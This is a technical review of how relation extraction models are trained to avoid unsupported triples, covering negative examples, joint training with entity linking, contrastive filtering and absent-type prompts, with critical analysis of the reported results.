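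Training on both REBEL and WebIE gave the best results on REBEL and on Wiki-NRE, which none of the models had trained on. F1 on Wiki-NRE was 43.70%, compared with 38.24% for REBEL alone and 37.06% for WebIE alone. But negative accuracy fell from 87.99% to 76.43%, which means the share of fact-free sentences from which the model extracted a triple nearly doubled. F1 on WebIE hardly changed, because the model also found more of the real facts.

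The simplest explanation for the fall is that adding REBEL lowered the share of negative examples in the training data. Negative examples make up half of WebIE, but adding the whole REBEL training set would reduce their share to about 17%. Whitehouse and colleagues used a subset of REBEL, so the true share was somewhat higher. By the argument above, a lower share makes the model more likely to start a triple in uncertain cases. Adding more negative examples along with REBEL might have prevented the fall, but Whitehouse and colleagues did not try this.

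Dilution is probably not the whole explanation. When Whitehouse and colleagues started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, adding REBEL diluted the negative examples just as much but reduced negative accuracy much less, from 90.07% to 87.45%. Pretraining may have made the model more likely to output facts once REBEL trained it to do so. The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, because when they trained the pretrained model on WebIE alone, they used a sixth of the usual learning rate to keep training stable. Some of the extra triples may also have been correct, if the sentences stated facts that Wikidata lacks.

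The difference would matter more on raw web text than in the test, where half of the sentences contain facts. Suppose that only 100 of every 1,000 web sentences contain facts. At the measured rates, the WebIE model would write triples for about 108 of the 900 fact-free sentences. The model trained on both datasets would do so for about 212, more than twice the number of sentences that contain facts. The real numbers could be higher or lower, depending on how many of the fact-free sentences mention several entities.

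A model can also score well on negative accuracy by writing very little, so the measure is informative only alongside recall. In a test on translated sentences, a multilingual model reached 98.64% negative accuracy in Hindi but wrote nothing for 67.55% of the sentences that did contain facts.

### Datasets with negative examples but no entity links

Two earlier extraction datasets, TACRED and WebRED, also include negative examples. Both have a larger share of them and better labels than WebIE, but neither links its entities to a knowledge base.

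| Dataset | Sentences | Negative examples | Entity links | Human-labelled triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 106,264 | 79.5% | No | All |
| WebRED | 117,717 | 65% | No | All |
| REBEL | 3,059,894 | None | Yes | None |
| WebIE | 1,649,167 | 50% | Yes | About 1% |

TACRED and WebRED also define negative examples differently. Each example marks two entities, and a negative example is a pair with no listed relation, even if the sentence states other facts. Training on such pairs teaches a model to reject a proposed relation, but not to find entities, match them to Wikidata or decide that a whole sentence contains nothing to extract. Closed extraction requires all three, which is why Whitehouse and colleagues accepted noisier labels in exchange for entity links and a dataset more than ten times as large.

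### Negative examples for large language models

Large language models can follow an instruction to output nothing, but research from 2025 and 2026 shows that many need training to do it reliably. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* covers eight datasets that include unrelated entity pairs. On average, Qwen2.5-14B asserted a relation for 80.7% of those pairs when given only instructions, and 53.6% when the prompt included worked examples. Training on each dataset's labelled examples, including the unrelated pairs, lowered the average to 42.5%.

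The benefit varied widely. After training, the rate was 13.4% on TACRED but 56.8% on SciERC, even though unrelated pairs make up a larger share of SciERC (90.2%, against 79.4% for TACRED). A large share of negative examples is therefore not enough to ensure a low rate. Label quality may matter too. The rate after training was highest, at 65.1%, on NYT11, which has by far the most training examples of the eight datasets. Its builders aligned newspaper articles with Freebase, an older knowledge base, and this distant supervision probably produced many false labels. But the model also did worst on NYT11 before training, when it asserted a relation for every unrelated pair, so the high rate after training is only suggestive evidence that false labels caused it.

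Small models can learn to abstain if their training data suits the task. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and compared them with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received a list of relations but no examples. On TACRED, a trained model with 0.5 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for GPT-5.4 and 0.45 for Claude. This F1 doesn't count correct "no relation" answers as successes, but each false relation lowers precision. The small model also learned from training how TACRED's annotators used each label, so the gap can't be attributed only to training on sentences with no relation.

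In the same study, a trained 3-billion-parameter Llama model correctly abstained on all 1,805 passages labelled "none" in a dataset of fiction. This may mean that the passages were easy to recognise.

Too many negative examples can hurt a model's performance. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025) varied their number when training models to predict relations between arguments. ChatGLM, a language model, did best with three negative examples per argument, while the smaller RoBERTa did worst with three. Both performed poorly when the share of negative examples was very high. The task differs from extracting facts about entities, but the result suggests that developers should tune the ratio for each model.

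Many current systems ask a model to fill in a form, and a document may not contain a value for every field. A field that should stay empty is then the equivalent of a negative example. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of extraction, counts a value as a hallucination when the correct entry is null, and a missing value as an omission when the document supplies one. A similar problem arises when the prompt lists relation types to look for. In *IEPile*, Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) explain that a model trained only on lists of types present in the text will tend to produce an answer for every type it is asked about.

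Allowing an empty answer does not ensure that a model will use it. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked 13 models to describe the public reaction to social media posts, showing them how many replies the posts had received but not what the replies said. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in all 40 trials when the form required an answer in every field, but in none when the form also accepted "insufficient evidence". Even with that option, the nine open-weight models invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%.

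Usman concludes that declining to answer is a trained behaviour and not a product of scale. In the Claude family, the smallest and largest models both did better than Sonnet, the middle one. This counts against a simple effect of size, but Usman compared finished models and did not train any, so the role of training is an inference. Whatever Sonnet had learned was also specific to the subject. When the form instead concerned a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed, Sonnet always refused to fill it in. If that is typical, training on empty fields in one kind of document may not carry over to another.

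## Training extraction together with entity linking

Negative examples teach a model when to write nothing, but they do not connect the entities in a triple to the words in the sentence. Whitehouse and colleagues tried to make this connection with joint training (training one model on two or more objectives together). Their models learned both to extract triples and to link entities, which requires writing each mention span beside its entry in the knowledge base. The researchers compared three ways of combining the two tasks. The reported gains are small, and the largest may belong to a different model.

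### Why writing mention spans might help

Stored facts can supply an entity's name, but they are less useful for predicting its mention span. In Whitehouse and colleagues' example sentence, "Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii", the writer could have used "Obama", "Barack Obama" or "President Obama". A model that guessed evenly among the three would give the correct span a probability of one third, adding about 1.10 to the loss. Copying the span from the sentence could raise that probability to 0.99 and reduce the added loss to 0.01. Training on spans therefore favors a model that uses the sentence, while training on triples alone may not.

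This pressure is weaker when the span and the knowledge base name are identical. A model that recalled "Honolulu" from memory could write it as both the span and the name without using the text. A model might also learn to copy from the text when listing entities but still rely on memory when writing triples. Even a correctly copied mention span is evidence only for the entity, so the relation in a triple could still lack support in the text.

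### One sentence through the three strategies

In standard training, the input is the Obama sentence and the target is:

> SUBJECT Barack Obama RELATION place of birth OBJECT Honolulu END SUBJECT Barack Obama RELATION place of birth OBJECT Hawaii END

The linking task has a target of its own, which gives each mention span, a separator and the matching Wikipedia title, in the order of the text:

> Obama # Barack Obama | Honolulu # Honolulu | Hawaii # Hawaii

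Entity-Prompt joins the two targets into one output, with the linked entities first. The input does not change.

> ENTITIES Obama # Barack Obama | Honolulu # Honolulu | Hawaii # Hawaii TRIPLES SUBJECT Barack Obama RELATION place of birth OBJECT Honolulu END SUBJECT Barack Obama RELATION place of birth OBJECT Hawaii END

The list includes only entities that take part in a triple, so it is narrower than the output of ordinary entity linking. For a negative example, the list would presumably be empty even if the text names several entities. The model therefore has to select the relevant entities before it generates any triples.

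If x is the sentence, e the list of linked entities and t the triples, the model now learns the probability of both together:

p(e, t | x) = p(e | x) × p(t | e, x)

The second factor shows what distinguishes Entity-Prompt, which is that the model has the linked entities in its context while it writes the triples. This could prevent some hallucinations. Suppose a sentence says only that Obama gave a speech in Chicago. In standard extraction, once the model has written "Barack Obama RELATION place of birth OBJECT", Honolulu becomes a likely continuation. With Entity-Prompt, the model writes the entity list first, before any relation that would make Honolulu likely. If the list omits Honolulu, a model that has learned to take its entities from the list is less likely to add it later.

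However, a mistake in the list can spread to the triples. Obama is also a city in Japan, and a model that linked the span to the city would probably write facts about the city. This is the same exposure bias problem, but errors can now also start in the entity list. The model can also write triples with entities that are not in the list.

Artificial-Prompt keeps the two targets separate and adds a token to the start of the input to select one of them. Each sentence becomes two training examples:

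> Input: LINK Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii.
> Target: Obama # Barack Obama | Honolulu # Honolulu | Hawaii # Hawaii

> Input: EXTRACT Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii.
> Target: SUBJECT Barack Obama RELATION place of birth OBJECT Honolulu END SUBJECT Barack Obama RELATION place of birth OBJECT Hawaii END

The method shuffles extraction and linking examples together during training and marks each with a task token. This approach comes from machine translation, where a similar token sets the language in which a multilingual model writes. The two task tokens are new to the vocabulary, so they carry no meaning from pretraining. In use, the model receives the extraction token and writes only triples. It is not given a list of linked entities, so any benefit from linking must come through the weights that the two tasks share.

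2LM-Heads also relies on shared weights, but it separates the tasks at the output. A language model head is the final layer, which turns the decoder's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. 2LM-Heads adds a second head, which starts as a copy of the first. The encoder reads the sentence once. The same decoder then processes both targets, with one head predicting the triples and the other predicting the linked entities. The training loss is a weighted sum:

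L = αL_IE + (1 − α)L_EL

L_IE is the loss on the triples, L_EL is the loss on the linked entities, and the weight α sets how much the triples count. If α is 0.75 and the two losses are 0.8 and 0.4, the total is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Setting α to 0.5 weights extraction and linking equally, and setting it to 1 removes the linking loss from the total. Whitehouse and colleagues tried 0.5 and 0.75.

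### Costs in training and in use

Of the three methods, only 2LM-Heads changes BART's architecture, by adding the extra output layer. Whitehouse and colleagues write that Entity-Prompt adds no training overhead, but that Artificial-Prompt and 2LM-Heads may take twice as long to train because each sentence has two separate targets. Standard training took about 1.5 hours per pass through the data on eight GPUs, for at most 30 passes, so a full run could take up to about 45 hours, or 90 if the time doubles.

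Entity-Prompt makes inference slower. Its target for the Obama sentence is 70% longer than the standard one, counting words and markers, and decoding time grows roughly in proportion to output length. Artificial-Prompt and 2LM-Heads can generate triples at the usual speed, but a user who also wants the mention spans has to generate them separately. Those spans may disagree with the triples because the model generates the two outputs independently.

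The methods also differ in how easily developers can add tasks. Whitehouse (2024), whose doctoral thesis *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* includes a chapter on this work, notes that each new task requires only another token in Artificial-Prompt but another head in 2LM-Heads.

### Reported results

The table gives scores for BART models trained from random weights. Decoding allowed only valid entity and relation names, although for Entity-Prompt this applied only to the triples. The WebIE columns cover the part of the test set that crowd workers checked. Each strategy has one model trained on WebIE and another trained on REBEL.

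| Training | WebIE precision | WebIE recall | WebIE F1 | REBEL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples only | 52.95% | 46.60% | 49.57% | 68.58% |
| Entity-Prompt | 51.90% | 54.28% | 53.06% | 67.72% |
| Artificial-Prompt | 53.86% | 48.18% | 50.86% | 68.50% |
| 2LM-Heads | 51.07% | 49.59% | 50.32% | 68.91% |

All three strategies improve on the baseline's F1 on WebIE, by 0.75 to 3.49 points. On REBEL, only 2LM-Heads improves on the baseline, by 0.33 points. Without restricted decoding, Entity-Prompt's F1 on REBEL is 63.17%, compared with 66.07% for the baseline.

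Other changes had larger effects. Pretrained BART reached an F1 of 61.13% on the same WebIE sentences after standard training on WebIE alone. That is 11.56 points above the randomly initialised baseline and well above the score of every linking strategy in the table.

### Whether the models became more faithful

In their abstract, Whitehouse and colleagues say that adding linking objectives "improves the faithfulness" of their models. They support this with F1 scores, which measure agreement with the gold triples, but did not report checking whether the input sentences supported the models' output. On their conference poster, they claim more modestly that linking improves results and offers "more explainability".

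F1 can rise while a model writes more unsupported triples. The precision and recall figures imply that for every 100 gold triples in WebIE, the baseline wrote about 88 triples, of which 41 matched no gold triple. Entity-Prompt wrote about 105, of which 50 matched none, so it added about eight correct triples and about nine unmatched ones. Not every unmatched triple is a hallucination, but these figures are not evidence that hallucinations became rarer. 2LM-Heads wrote about 48 unmatched triples, also more than the baseline. Artificial-Prompt improved precision by almost a point but still wrote about 41 unmatched triples.

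The results on REBEL look more like what a grounding method should produce. Entity-Prompt raised precision from 66.89% to 67.91%, but recall fell from 70.37% to 67.54%, and F1 fell too. The model produced fewer triples overall, and the number of unmatched triples per 100 gold triples fell from about 35 to 32.

Negative examples test for hallucination more directly, since any triple that a model writes for a sentence with no facts is probably unsupported. Whitehouse reports that performance on these examples did not vary significantly between the training approaches, but gives no separate figures. The baseline already wrote nothing for 95.04% of the negative examples in the annotated test set, so there was little room to improve.

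Starting from random weights also limits what the experiment can show. One reason to teach a model mention spans is to stop it from using facts it stored in pretraining. These models had no pretraining, so although they could still memorise facts from the extraction data, they are not the kind of model that most needs grounding in the text. A pretrained model might benefit more from linking because it has more stored facts that could override the text, or less because it has already learned that "Obama" usually means Barack Obama. Whitehouse and colleagues do not report results for any of the three strategies on pretrained BART.

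It is also unclear how much of the smaller gains is due to chance. Models trained on the same data from different random starting weights usually get slightly different scores, and researchers can measure this variation by repeating the training. The published version of the WebIE paper includes a checklist with an item on whether the paper gives error bars or says that the results came from a single run. Whitehouse and colleagues ticked this item and pointed to their results section, which has no error bars and doesn't give the number of runs.

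With about 20,000 gold triples in the test set, recall has a standard error of about 0.35 points from the choice of test sentences, and somewhat more because triples from the same sentence are not independent. Variation between training runs adds to this error. The gains of 0.75 points on WebIE and 0.33 on REBEL for 2LM-Heads could easily be chance, especially as the REBEL figure is the better result from two settings of α. Whitehouse and colleagues say that Artificial-Prompt, which gained 1.29 points on WebIE, was not significantly different from the baseline.

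### Matching scores for two different models

Entity-Prompt's 3.49-point gain on WebIE is harder to dismiss as chance, but a more basic problem is that its scores are almost identical to those of another model in the same paper, which was trained on REBEL and WebIE together without a linking task.

| Model and decoding | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-Prompt, restricted | 51.90% | 54.28% | 53.06% |
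| Plain model trained on both datasets, restricted | 51.89% | 54.28% | 53.06% |
| Entity-Prompt, unrestricted | 49.64% | 51.62% | 50.61% |
| Plain model trained on both datasets, unrestricted | 49.64% | 51.62% | 50.61% |

F1 follows from precision and recall, so each model has four independent figures here. Three are the same for both models to two decimal places, and the fourth differs by 0.01. Two models with different training data and output formats would almost never agree this closely. Most likely, one model's results appear under both names by mistake.

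The match appears in the preprint, in the version Whitehouse and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2023, and in the thesis chapter of March 2024. The poster repeats the figures for restricted decoding. None of these versions mentions the match.

The disputed figures seem to fit the plain, randomly initialised model better. When Whitehouse and colleagues added REBEL to the training data of pretrained BART, precision fell by 3.29 points on the full WebIE test set and 1.78 on the annotated part, while recall rose by 4.24 and 5.34. If the disputed figures belong to the plain model, adding REBEL affected it in a very similar way. Precision fell by 2.68 points on the full set and 1.06 on the annotated part, while recall rose by 6.90 and 7.68. For both models, the loss of precision is about 1.5 points smaller on the annotated part and the gain in recall is about one point larger.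 Results from a linking strategy would be unlikely to fit this pattern.

This evidence is indirect, and only the original outputs or a new training run could settle the question. If the figures belong to the plain model, it is unknown whether Entity-Prompt helps or hurts performance on WebIE. If they belong to Entity-Prompt, its reported gain is correct and the plain model's scores on the annotated set are wrong. The problem does not extend to REBEL, where Entity-Prompt's F1 of 67.72% differs from the plain combined model's 69.45%.

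The uncertainty matters because the broader conclusions depend on the Entity-Prompt result. In the thesis abstract, Whitehouse says that training with entity planning, together with negative examples, "significantly improves performance". Negative examples have other support, but the Entity-Prompt row is the main evidence for entity planning on web text. Without that row, the WebIE experiments show that the other two strategies improve F1 by about one point, and neither strategy has the model plan its entities before writing.

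### Entity planning in summarisation

Whitehouse and colleagues took the idea for Entity-Prompt from research on summarization, which they say shows that planning is effective against hallucination. The earlier results are less favorable to planning on its own. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained models to write an entity chain before each summary. The chain lists the names, dates and numbers that the summary will mention. For one football story, a model wrote the chain "Walsall | Falkirk | Liam Leahy | two" and then a summary saying that Walsall had signed Falkirk defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal.

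Neither "Liam" nor "two" was in the article. The player's first name was Luke. Planning had not prevented the hallucination, but it had put the invented details in a list where a program could find them. The researchers deleted every entity, or part of one, that did not occur in the article. The model then wrote a new summary from the edited chain and called the player only "Leahy".

They measured the effect on XSum, a dataset of BBC news stories with one-sentence summaries. The table shows the share of names, dates and numbers in the summaries that also appeared in the article. The first results column covers articles whose reference summary used only entities from the article, and the second covers the rest.

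| Method | All reference entities in the article | Some reference entities from outside |
|---|---|---|
| No planning | 80.0% | 36.1% |
| Planning | 77.0% | 31.7% |
| Planning, also used in pretraining | 75.1% | 35.7% |
| As above, with unsupported entities deleted from the plan | 94.3% | 74.6% |

Planning alone slightly lowered the share of supported entities on both sets, while editing the plan raised it sharply. Narayan and colleagues write that the planning objective "itself does not ensure faithfulness", because a model trained on summaries with unsupported entities will put such entities in its plans.

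Human ratings support editing less strongly. People rated the faithfulness of summaries of 50 articles from each set on a scale from 1 to 5. Editing raised the average from 3.31 to 3.53 on the second set, but on the first it was 4.13 before and 4.09 after, so removing unsupported entities made little difference to the ratings there. A summary can still name the right people but say they did something they did not do, just as a triple can join two real mentions with the wrong relation.

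Cleaner training data also helped. Narayan and colleagues removed every training example whose summary contained an entity missing from the article, which cut the training set from 204,000 examples to 62,700. Even without planning, the model's share of supported entities on the first set rose from 80.0% to 88.7%. WebIE's labels avoid part of this problem because distant supervision begins with entities that a linking program found in the sentence. But the program sometimes links a span to the wrong entry, and a model trained on its output can learn to repeat the wrong link in both the entity list and the triples.

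The editing step should work even better for extraction than for summarisation. Entity-Prompt generates both the mention span and the knowledge base name, so a program could check that "UK" is in the sentence and keep its link to "United Kingdom". Searching the sentence for the full name would reject that link. The program could delete any entry whose span is missing, and the model could then generate triples from the remaining entries. Whitehouse and colleagues do not report trying this. The check would catch invented spans, but not real spans with a wrong link or an unsupported relation.

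### Mentions and types inside each triple

KnowGL, a system from IBM Research, puts the source words inside the triple instead of in a separate list. Rossiello, Chowdhury and colleagues (2022), in *KnowGL*, trained BART to write three items for each entity: its mention span, its name in Wikidata and its type. For part of the Obama sentence, with illustrative types, the output would be:

> [(Obama # Barack Obama # human) | place of birth | (Honolulu # Honolulu # city)]

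KnowGL ties the evidence to the fact more closely than Entity-Prompt does, because it gives a span for the subject and object of every triple. If a page mentions both "Obama" and "the president", a separate list could contain both spans for Barack Obama without showing which one a particular triple came from. However, KnowGL has to write an entity's span, name and type five times if the entity appears in five triples.

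Rossiello and colleagues hypothesise that the extra information acts as "an implicit constraint during decoding". The order of the items suggests how this could work. The model writes the subject's type before the relation, so after writing "human" it should be more likely to choose "place of birth" than "capital". It writes the object's type after the object's name, too late to affect the choice of that name. Types can only rule out implausible combinations. Honolulu's type fits "place of death" as well as it fits "place of birth", but the sentence does not support "place of death".

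KnowGL reached an F1 of 70.74% on REBEL, compared with 68.93% for GenIE. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the mentions and types. GenIE had found that random starting weights worked better than pretrained ones on REBEL, whereas KnowGL started from pretrained BART. Whitehouse and colleagues later fine-tuned pretrained BART on REBEL using ordinary triples, without KnowGL's extra annotations, and reached a slightly higher F1 of 71.14%.

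Even that comparison is uncertain, because the test sets may differ. Rossiello and colleagues used the test set that came with REBEL, while Whitehouse and colleagues, who compare their scores directly with KnowGL's, used a version limited to 857 relations. Rossiello and colleagues also don't report a fair test, which would train the same model on the same data with and without mentions and types. KnowGL's evaluation has the same weakness when used as evidence of faithfulness, because it also measures agreement with gold triples.

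### Joint training since 2024

Whitehouse left larger language models to future work. A search for studies from 2024 to 2026 found no test of Entity-Prompt, Artificial-Prompt or 2LM-Heads on such models, although one may exist. In related systems, researchers still train the two tasks together, mostly in models that do not write triples as text.

*ReLiK* (2024) performs closed extraction with a single model that finds mention spans, matches them to entities and scores the possible relations between each pair. Its training loss is the sum of four losses, for mention starts, mention ends, entity links and relations. This resembles 2LM-Heads with equal weights, but ReLiK ties its output more closely to the text. It scores relations only between spans it has found, so every entity in its output corresponds to a span in the sentence. It can still choose the wrong entity for a span or the wrong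 relation for a pair.

*GLiNER-Relex* (2026) also finds entities and classifies the relations between them, with adjustable weights for each loss:

L = λ_E L_ent + λ_A L_adj + λ_R L_rel

The first term trains the model to find entities, the optional middle term trains it to select which pairs of entities to consider, and the last trains it to classify relations. As with α in 2LM-Heads, developers can set the weights to favor one task over another. Most candidate entities and pairs are wrong, so the loss uses focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that can reduce the weight of examples the model already gets right. The released model sets this reduction to zero, which leaves a version of ordinary cross-entropy that balances positive and negative examples.

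Large language models can learn the linking task too. *OneGen* (2024) trains them to repeat the input sentence with markers around each mention, such as "Steve Jobs" and "Apple Inc" in "Steve Jobs founded Apple Inc." After each mention, the model produces a special token whose internal representation serves as a search query for the matching knowledge base entry. The model therefore doesn't have to write the entry's name from memory, as BART does in all three WebIE strategies. This training targets linking, so it doesn't show whether the same model would then extract more faithful triples.

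## Training the model to reject false triples and absent types

Training on entity linking gives a model more kinds of correct output but no examples of wrong output. Cross-entropy loss lowers the probability of wrong answers only indirectly. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of a correct answer such as "Ulm" lowers that of the alternatives. Two training methods show the model directly what to reject. CGT, a contrastive triple extraction model (Ye et al., 2020), learns to distinguish gold triples from corrupted copies. UIE, an extraction model (Lu et al., 2022), learns to reject entity and relation types that the prompt requests but the text lacks.

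### Telling gold triples from corrupted ones

CGT makes a false triple by replacing an entity in a gold one. For the sentence "Einstein was born in Ulm and later worked in Zurich", the gold triple (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Ulm) might become (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Zurich). A classifier reads the sentence together with one of these triples and estimates the probability that the triple is genuine. The classifier and the generator share one transformer, the kind of neural network behind BART and most current language models. Training minimises a weighted sum of their losses:

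L = L_generation + α L_contrastive

Ye and colleagues set α, the weight on the classifier's loss, to 0.1, which keeps generation as the main task. If the generation loss on a sentence is 0.80, and the classifier gives the gold triple a 0.9 probability of being correct and the corrupted one 0.3, the classifier's cross-entropy losses are about 0.11 and 0.36. Their average is 0.23, so the total loss is 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.823.

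The classifier has to use the words "born in" to distinguish Ulm from Zurich, and training adjusts the shared weights to help it do so. The generator may then use the same information when it chooses an object. But the contrastive loss does not measure what the generator writes, so a model could learn to recognise false triples and still produce them.

The two tasks need different attention masks. A transformer represents each token using information from other tokens, and the mask sets which ones it can use. When the generator predicts "Ulm", it can use the sentence and the tokens before "Ulm" in the output. If it could also use "Ulm" itself, it would learn to copy the answer. The classifier receives a finished triple and has no token to predict, so it can compare every token with every other. Under the generator's mask, the representations of the subject's tokens could not include information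 from the object. CGT mixes both kinds of example in its training batches and changes the mask to suit the task, so one set of weights can learn both.

### Discarding triples that score below 0.6

After training, CGT also uses the classifier to filter the generator's output, discarding any triple that it scores below 0.6. The filter can remove false triples but can't add facts that the generator missed, so a gain in precision may come with some loss of recall.

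The best threshold depends on how often the generator is wrong. Suppose the classifier was trained on equal numbers of gold and corrupted triples, but 90% of the triples that the generator writes are correct. A score of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1 that a triple is correct if correct and incorrect triples are equally common. Because correct triples are nine times as common in the generator's output, the actual odds are 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93%. A cutoff of 0.6 would therefore discard many triples that are probably correct. This calculation assumes that the generator's mistakes resemble the corrupted triples used in training. If they are harder to detect, the filter will let more of them through.

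The classifier also isn't independent of the generator, because they share weights. If those weights strongly associate Einstein with Ulm, the generator may give Ulm as his birthplace when the input text doesn't support it, and the classifier may accept the triple.

Ye and colleagues reported that CGT outperformed their baselines on NYT, WebNLG and MIE, a dataset of Chinese medical dialogues. The journal version, *Contrastive Information Extraction With Generative Transformer* (2021), reports the same for ACE-2005 and MUC-4. These comparisons can't show how much the contrastive loss contributed, because CGT also differs from the baselines in its architecture and its filter. The NYT result is weak evidence of faithfulness, because most of that dataset's test triples also occur in its training set.

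### Whether random replacements resemble real errors

A classifier learns to detect the errors it trains on, so the choice of replacement entity matters. If the new entity comes from outside the sentence, the classifier can succeed by checking whether the name appears in the text. An entity from the same sentence makes the example harder, but the resulting triple can be true and still be labeled false. For example, if the sentence mentions "Ulm, Germany", replacing "Ulm" with "Germany" in the triple produces another triple that the text supports.

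Replacing entities also leaves the relation unchanged, although many unsupported triples join two real entities with the wrong relation. Ye and colleagues warned, for example, that a model might extract (Trump, born in, Queens) from a sentence about where he was raised. Entity replacement would produce that triple only if the gold data gave Trump another birthplace and the replacement was Queens.

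Later studies suggest that large language models' mistakes tend to be close to something in the text. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) describes a manual check of 104 biomedical concepts that a language model had assigned to passages but that were missing from the gold data. The passages supported 18 of them. The other 86 were errors, and 59 of those came from stretching partial evidence into a broader claim or inferring more than the passage warranted. In *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (2025), omissions and spans that partly overlapped a real mention made up 72.3% of errors on WNUT-17, an entity recognition dataset. Random replacement rarely produces errors like these. Both studies concern labelling concepts or entities, so the proportions for triples may differ.

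Developers could get more realistic false triples by running the model on labelled sentences and collecting its mistakes. The labels would have to be fairly complete, because correct triples missing from them would look like mistakes. In the biomedical check, 17.3% of the 104 apparent errors were correct, and a classifier trained on them would have learned to reject supported facts.

### Listing types that the text lacks

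UIE applies the idea of a negative example to individual types, so a sentence can contain some of the requested information and lack the rest. Its prompt lists the types of entity and relation to look for, followed by the text. For "Steve became CEO of Apple in 1997", the list might include "person" and "work for", which apply, and "vehicle" and "located in", which do not. The target output contains only the types that apply:

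> ((person: Steve (work for: Apple)))

When the list includes types that are absent from the text, the model has to check the text for each type instead of producing an answer for every one. During pretraining, Lu and colleagues added up to ten absent entity types and ten absent relations to each sentence's list.

The loss for this task is L_Pair, the cross-entropy of the correct output given the text and the mixed list of types. The full pretraining loss adds two others with equal weight:

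L = L_Pair + L_Record + L_Text

UIE starts from T5, an encoder-decoder model like BART. L_Record trains only the decoder, using structured records from Wikidata and ConceptNet, a knowledge base of common-sense facts, so that it learns UIE's output format. L_Text trains the model to restore Wikipedia text in which 15% of the tokens are hidden, which helps it retain the ordinary meanings of words.

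Lu and colleagues removed one loss at a time, then fine-tuned the model on each task. The table shows F1 on development data for relations, entities and event arguments, which are the participants in an event.

| Pretraining | Relations | Entities | Event arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 75.97% | 95.89% | 57.27% |
| Without L_Pair | 75.07% | 95.83% | 55.79% |
| Without L_Record | 75.68% | 95.69% | 57.60% |
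| Without L_Text | 75.70% | 95.66% | 54.16% |
| T5 without this pretraining | 72.12% | 95.29% | 54.42% |

For relations, all three losses together added 3.85 points, but removing any one of them lowered the score by less than a point, so the model seems to learn overlapping skills from them. The ablation does not test absent types separately, because removing L_Pair also removes all the paired text and facts.

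Lu and colleagues pretrained a version of UIE without type lists, and therefore without absent types. When fine-tuned on ten sentences per relation type, this version had an F1 for relations of 49.47%, compared with 52.39% for the full model. With one sentence per type, it scored 13.21%, compared with 22.05% for the full model. Some of the full model's advantage probably came from learning to read type lists, rather than from the absent types in them.

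### Giving the model a way to decline

Even with absent types in the prompt, the model can still start an entry by mistake. Suppose it writes "(facility:" for the sentence about Steve. In ordinary training, a real facility always follows those words, so the model has learned no other way to continue and will probably name "Apple" or some other span. This is a case of exposure bias, and UIE deals with it by adding an exit. During fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues randomly insert entries for absent types into the target output, each with a null marker in place of a span:

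> ((person: Steve (work for: Apple)) (facility: NULL))

When the model is in use, the system ignores any entry that ends in the null marker. The insertions may lead the model to start more entries for absent types, but this does no harm if it ends them with the null marker. Suppose the chance of starting a false "facility" entry rises from 5% to 15%, and the model ends 95% of these entries with the null marker. The chance of a false facility in the final output then falls from 5% to 0.75%.

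Lu and colleagues tested the method on CoNLL03, a dataset of news sentences with four types of entity. They fine-tuned four models on ten sentences per type, with and without the null entries.

| Model | Precision without | Precision with | Recall without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIE | 68.13% | 79.54% | 67.85% | 72.63% |
| UIE pretrained without type lists | 69.55% | 78.96% | 63.69% | 70.50% |
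| T5-base | 56.17% | 74.12% | 56.00% | 61.72% |
| T5 v1.1 | 58.00% | 71.88% | 45.04% | 51.23% |

Precision rose by 13.16 points on average. Recall also rose, which a filter like CGT's could not achieve. One likely reason is that a wrong type counts as two errors. If the model labels Ulm as a person, it adds a false person and misses a real location, so preventing the wrong label may also let it produce the correct one.

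Pretraining with absent types did not raise precision by itself. In the table, UIE without the null entries had slightly lower precision than the version pretrained without type lists. Learning to reject absent types during fine-tuning made a much larger difference.

This evidence is strong but narrow. The task was to find entities, not relations between them, and the models had at most about 40 training sentences, too few to learn much about when a type is absent. The text was edited news instead of raw web pages. With thousands of sentences, ordinary fine-tuning might teach a model much of the same thing. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on full datasets, they tuned the probability of inserting a null entry and included zero among the candidate values.

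The null marker also can't stop a model from inventing a type outside the schema. In one case from *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)*, the text said that samples "were dispersed" in a solution, and a model labelled the event "Disperse", which was not one of the schema's 16 event types. The correct type was "Add".

### Choosing absent types for larger models

Developers of larger extraction models now widely train them on absent types. An influential early example was *UniversalNER* (2023), which fine-tuned LLaMA, an open language model, on entities that ChatGPT had labelled in 45,889 passages. The model answers a separate question for each entity type, and the correct answer is an empty list when the passage contains no entity of that type. The table shows average F1 on seven datasets for a version with 7 billion parameters.

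| Absent types in training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 31.5% |
| Chosen with equal probability | 47.7% |
| Chosen in proportion to their frequency in the data | 53.4% |

The choice of absent types probably matters because a model can learn to guess from a type's name whether the answer is empty. ChatGPT used 13,020 types, but the most common 1% of them, such as "person" and "location", accounted for 74% of the labels. If absent types are sampled uniformly, these common types appear in only about 1% of the questions with empty answers but in a large share of the questions with answers. The model can then guess that "person" has an answer and "pokemon" does not. Sampling absent types by frequency makes common types appear often in both groups, so the model has to read the passage.

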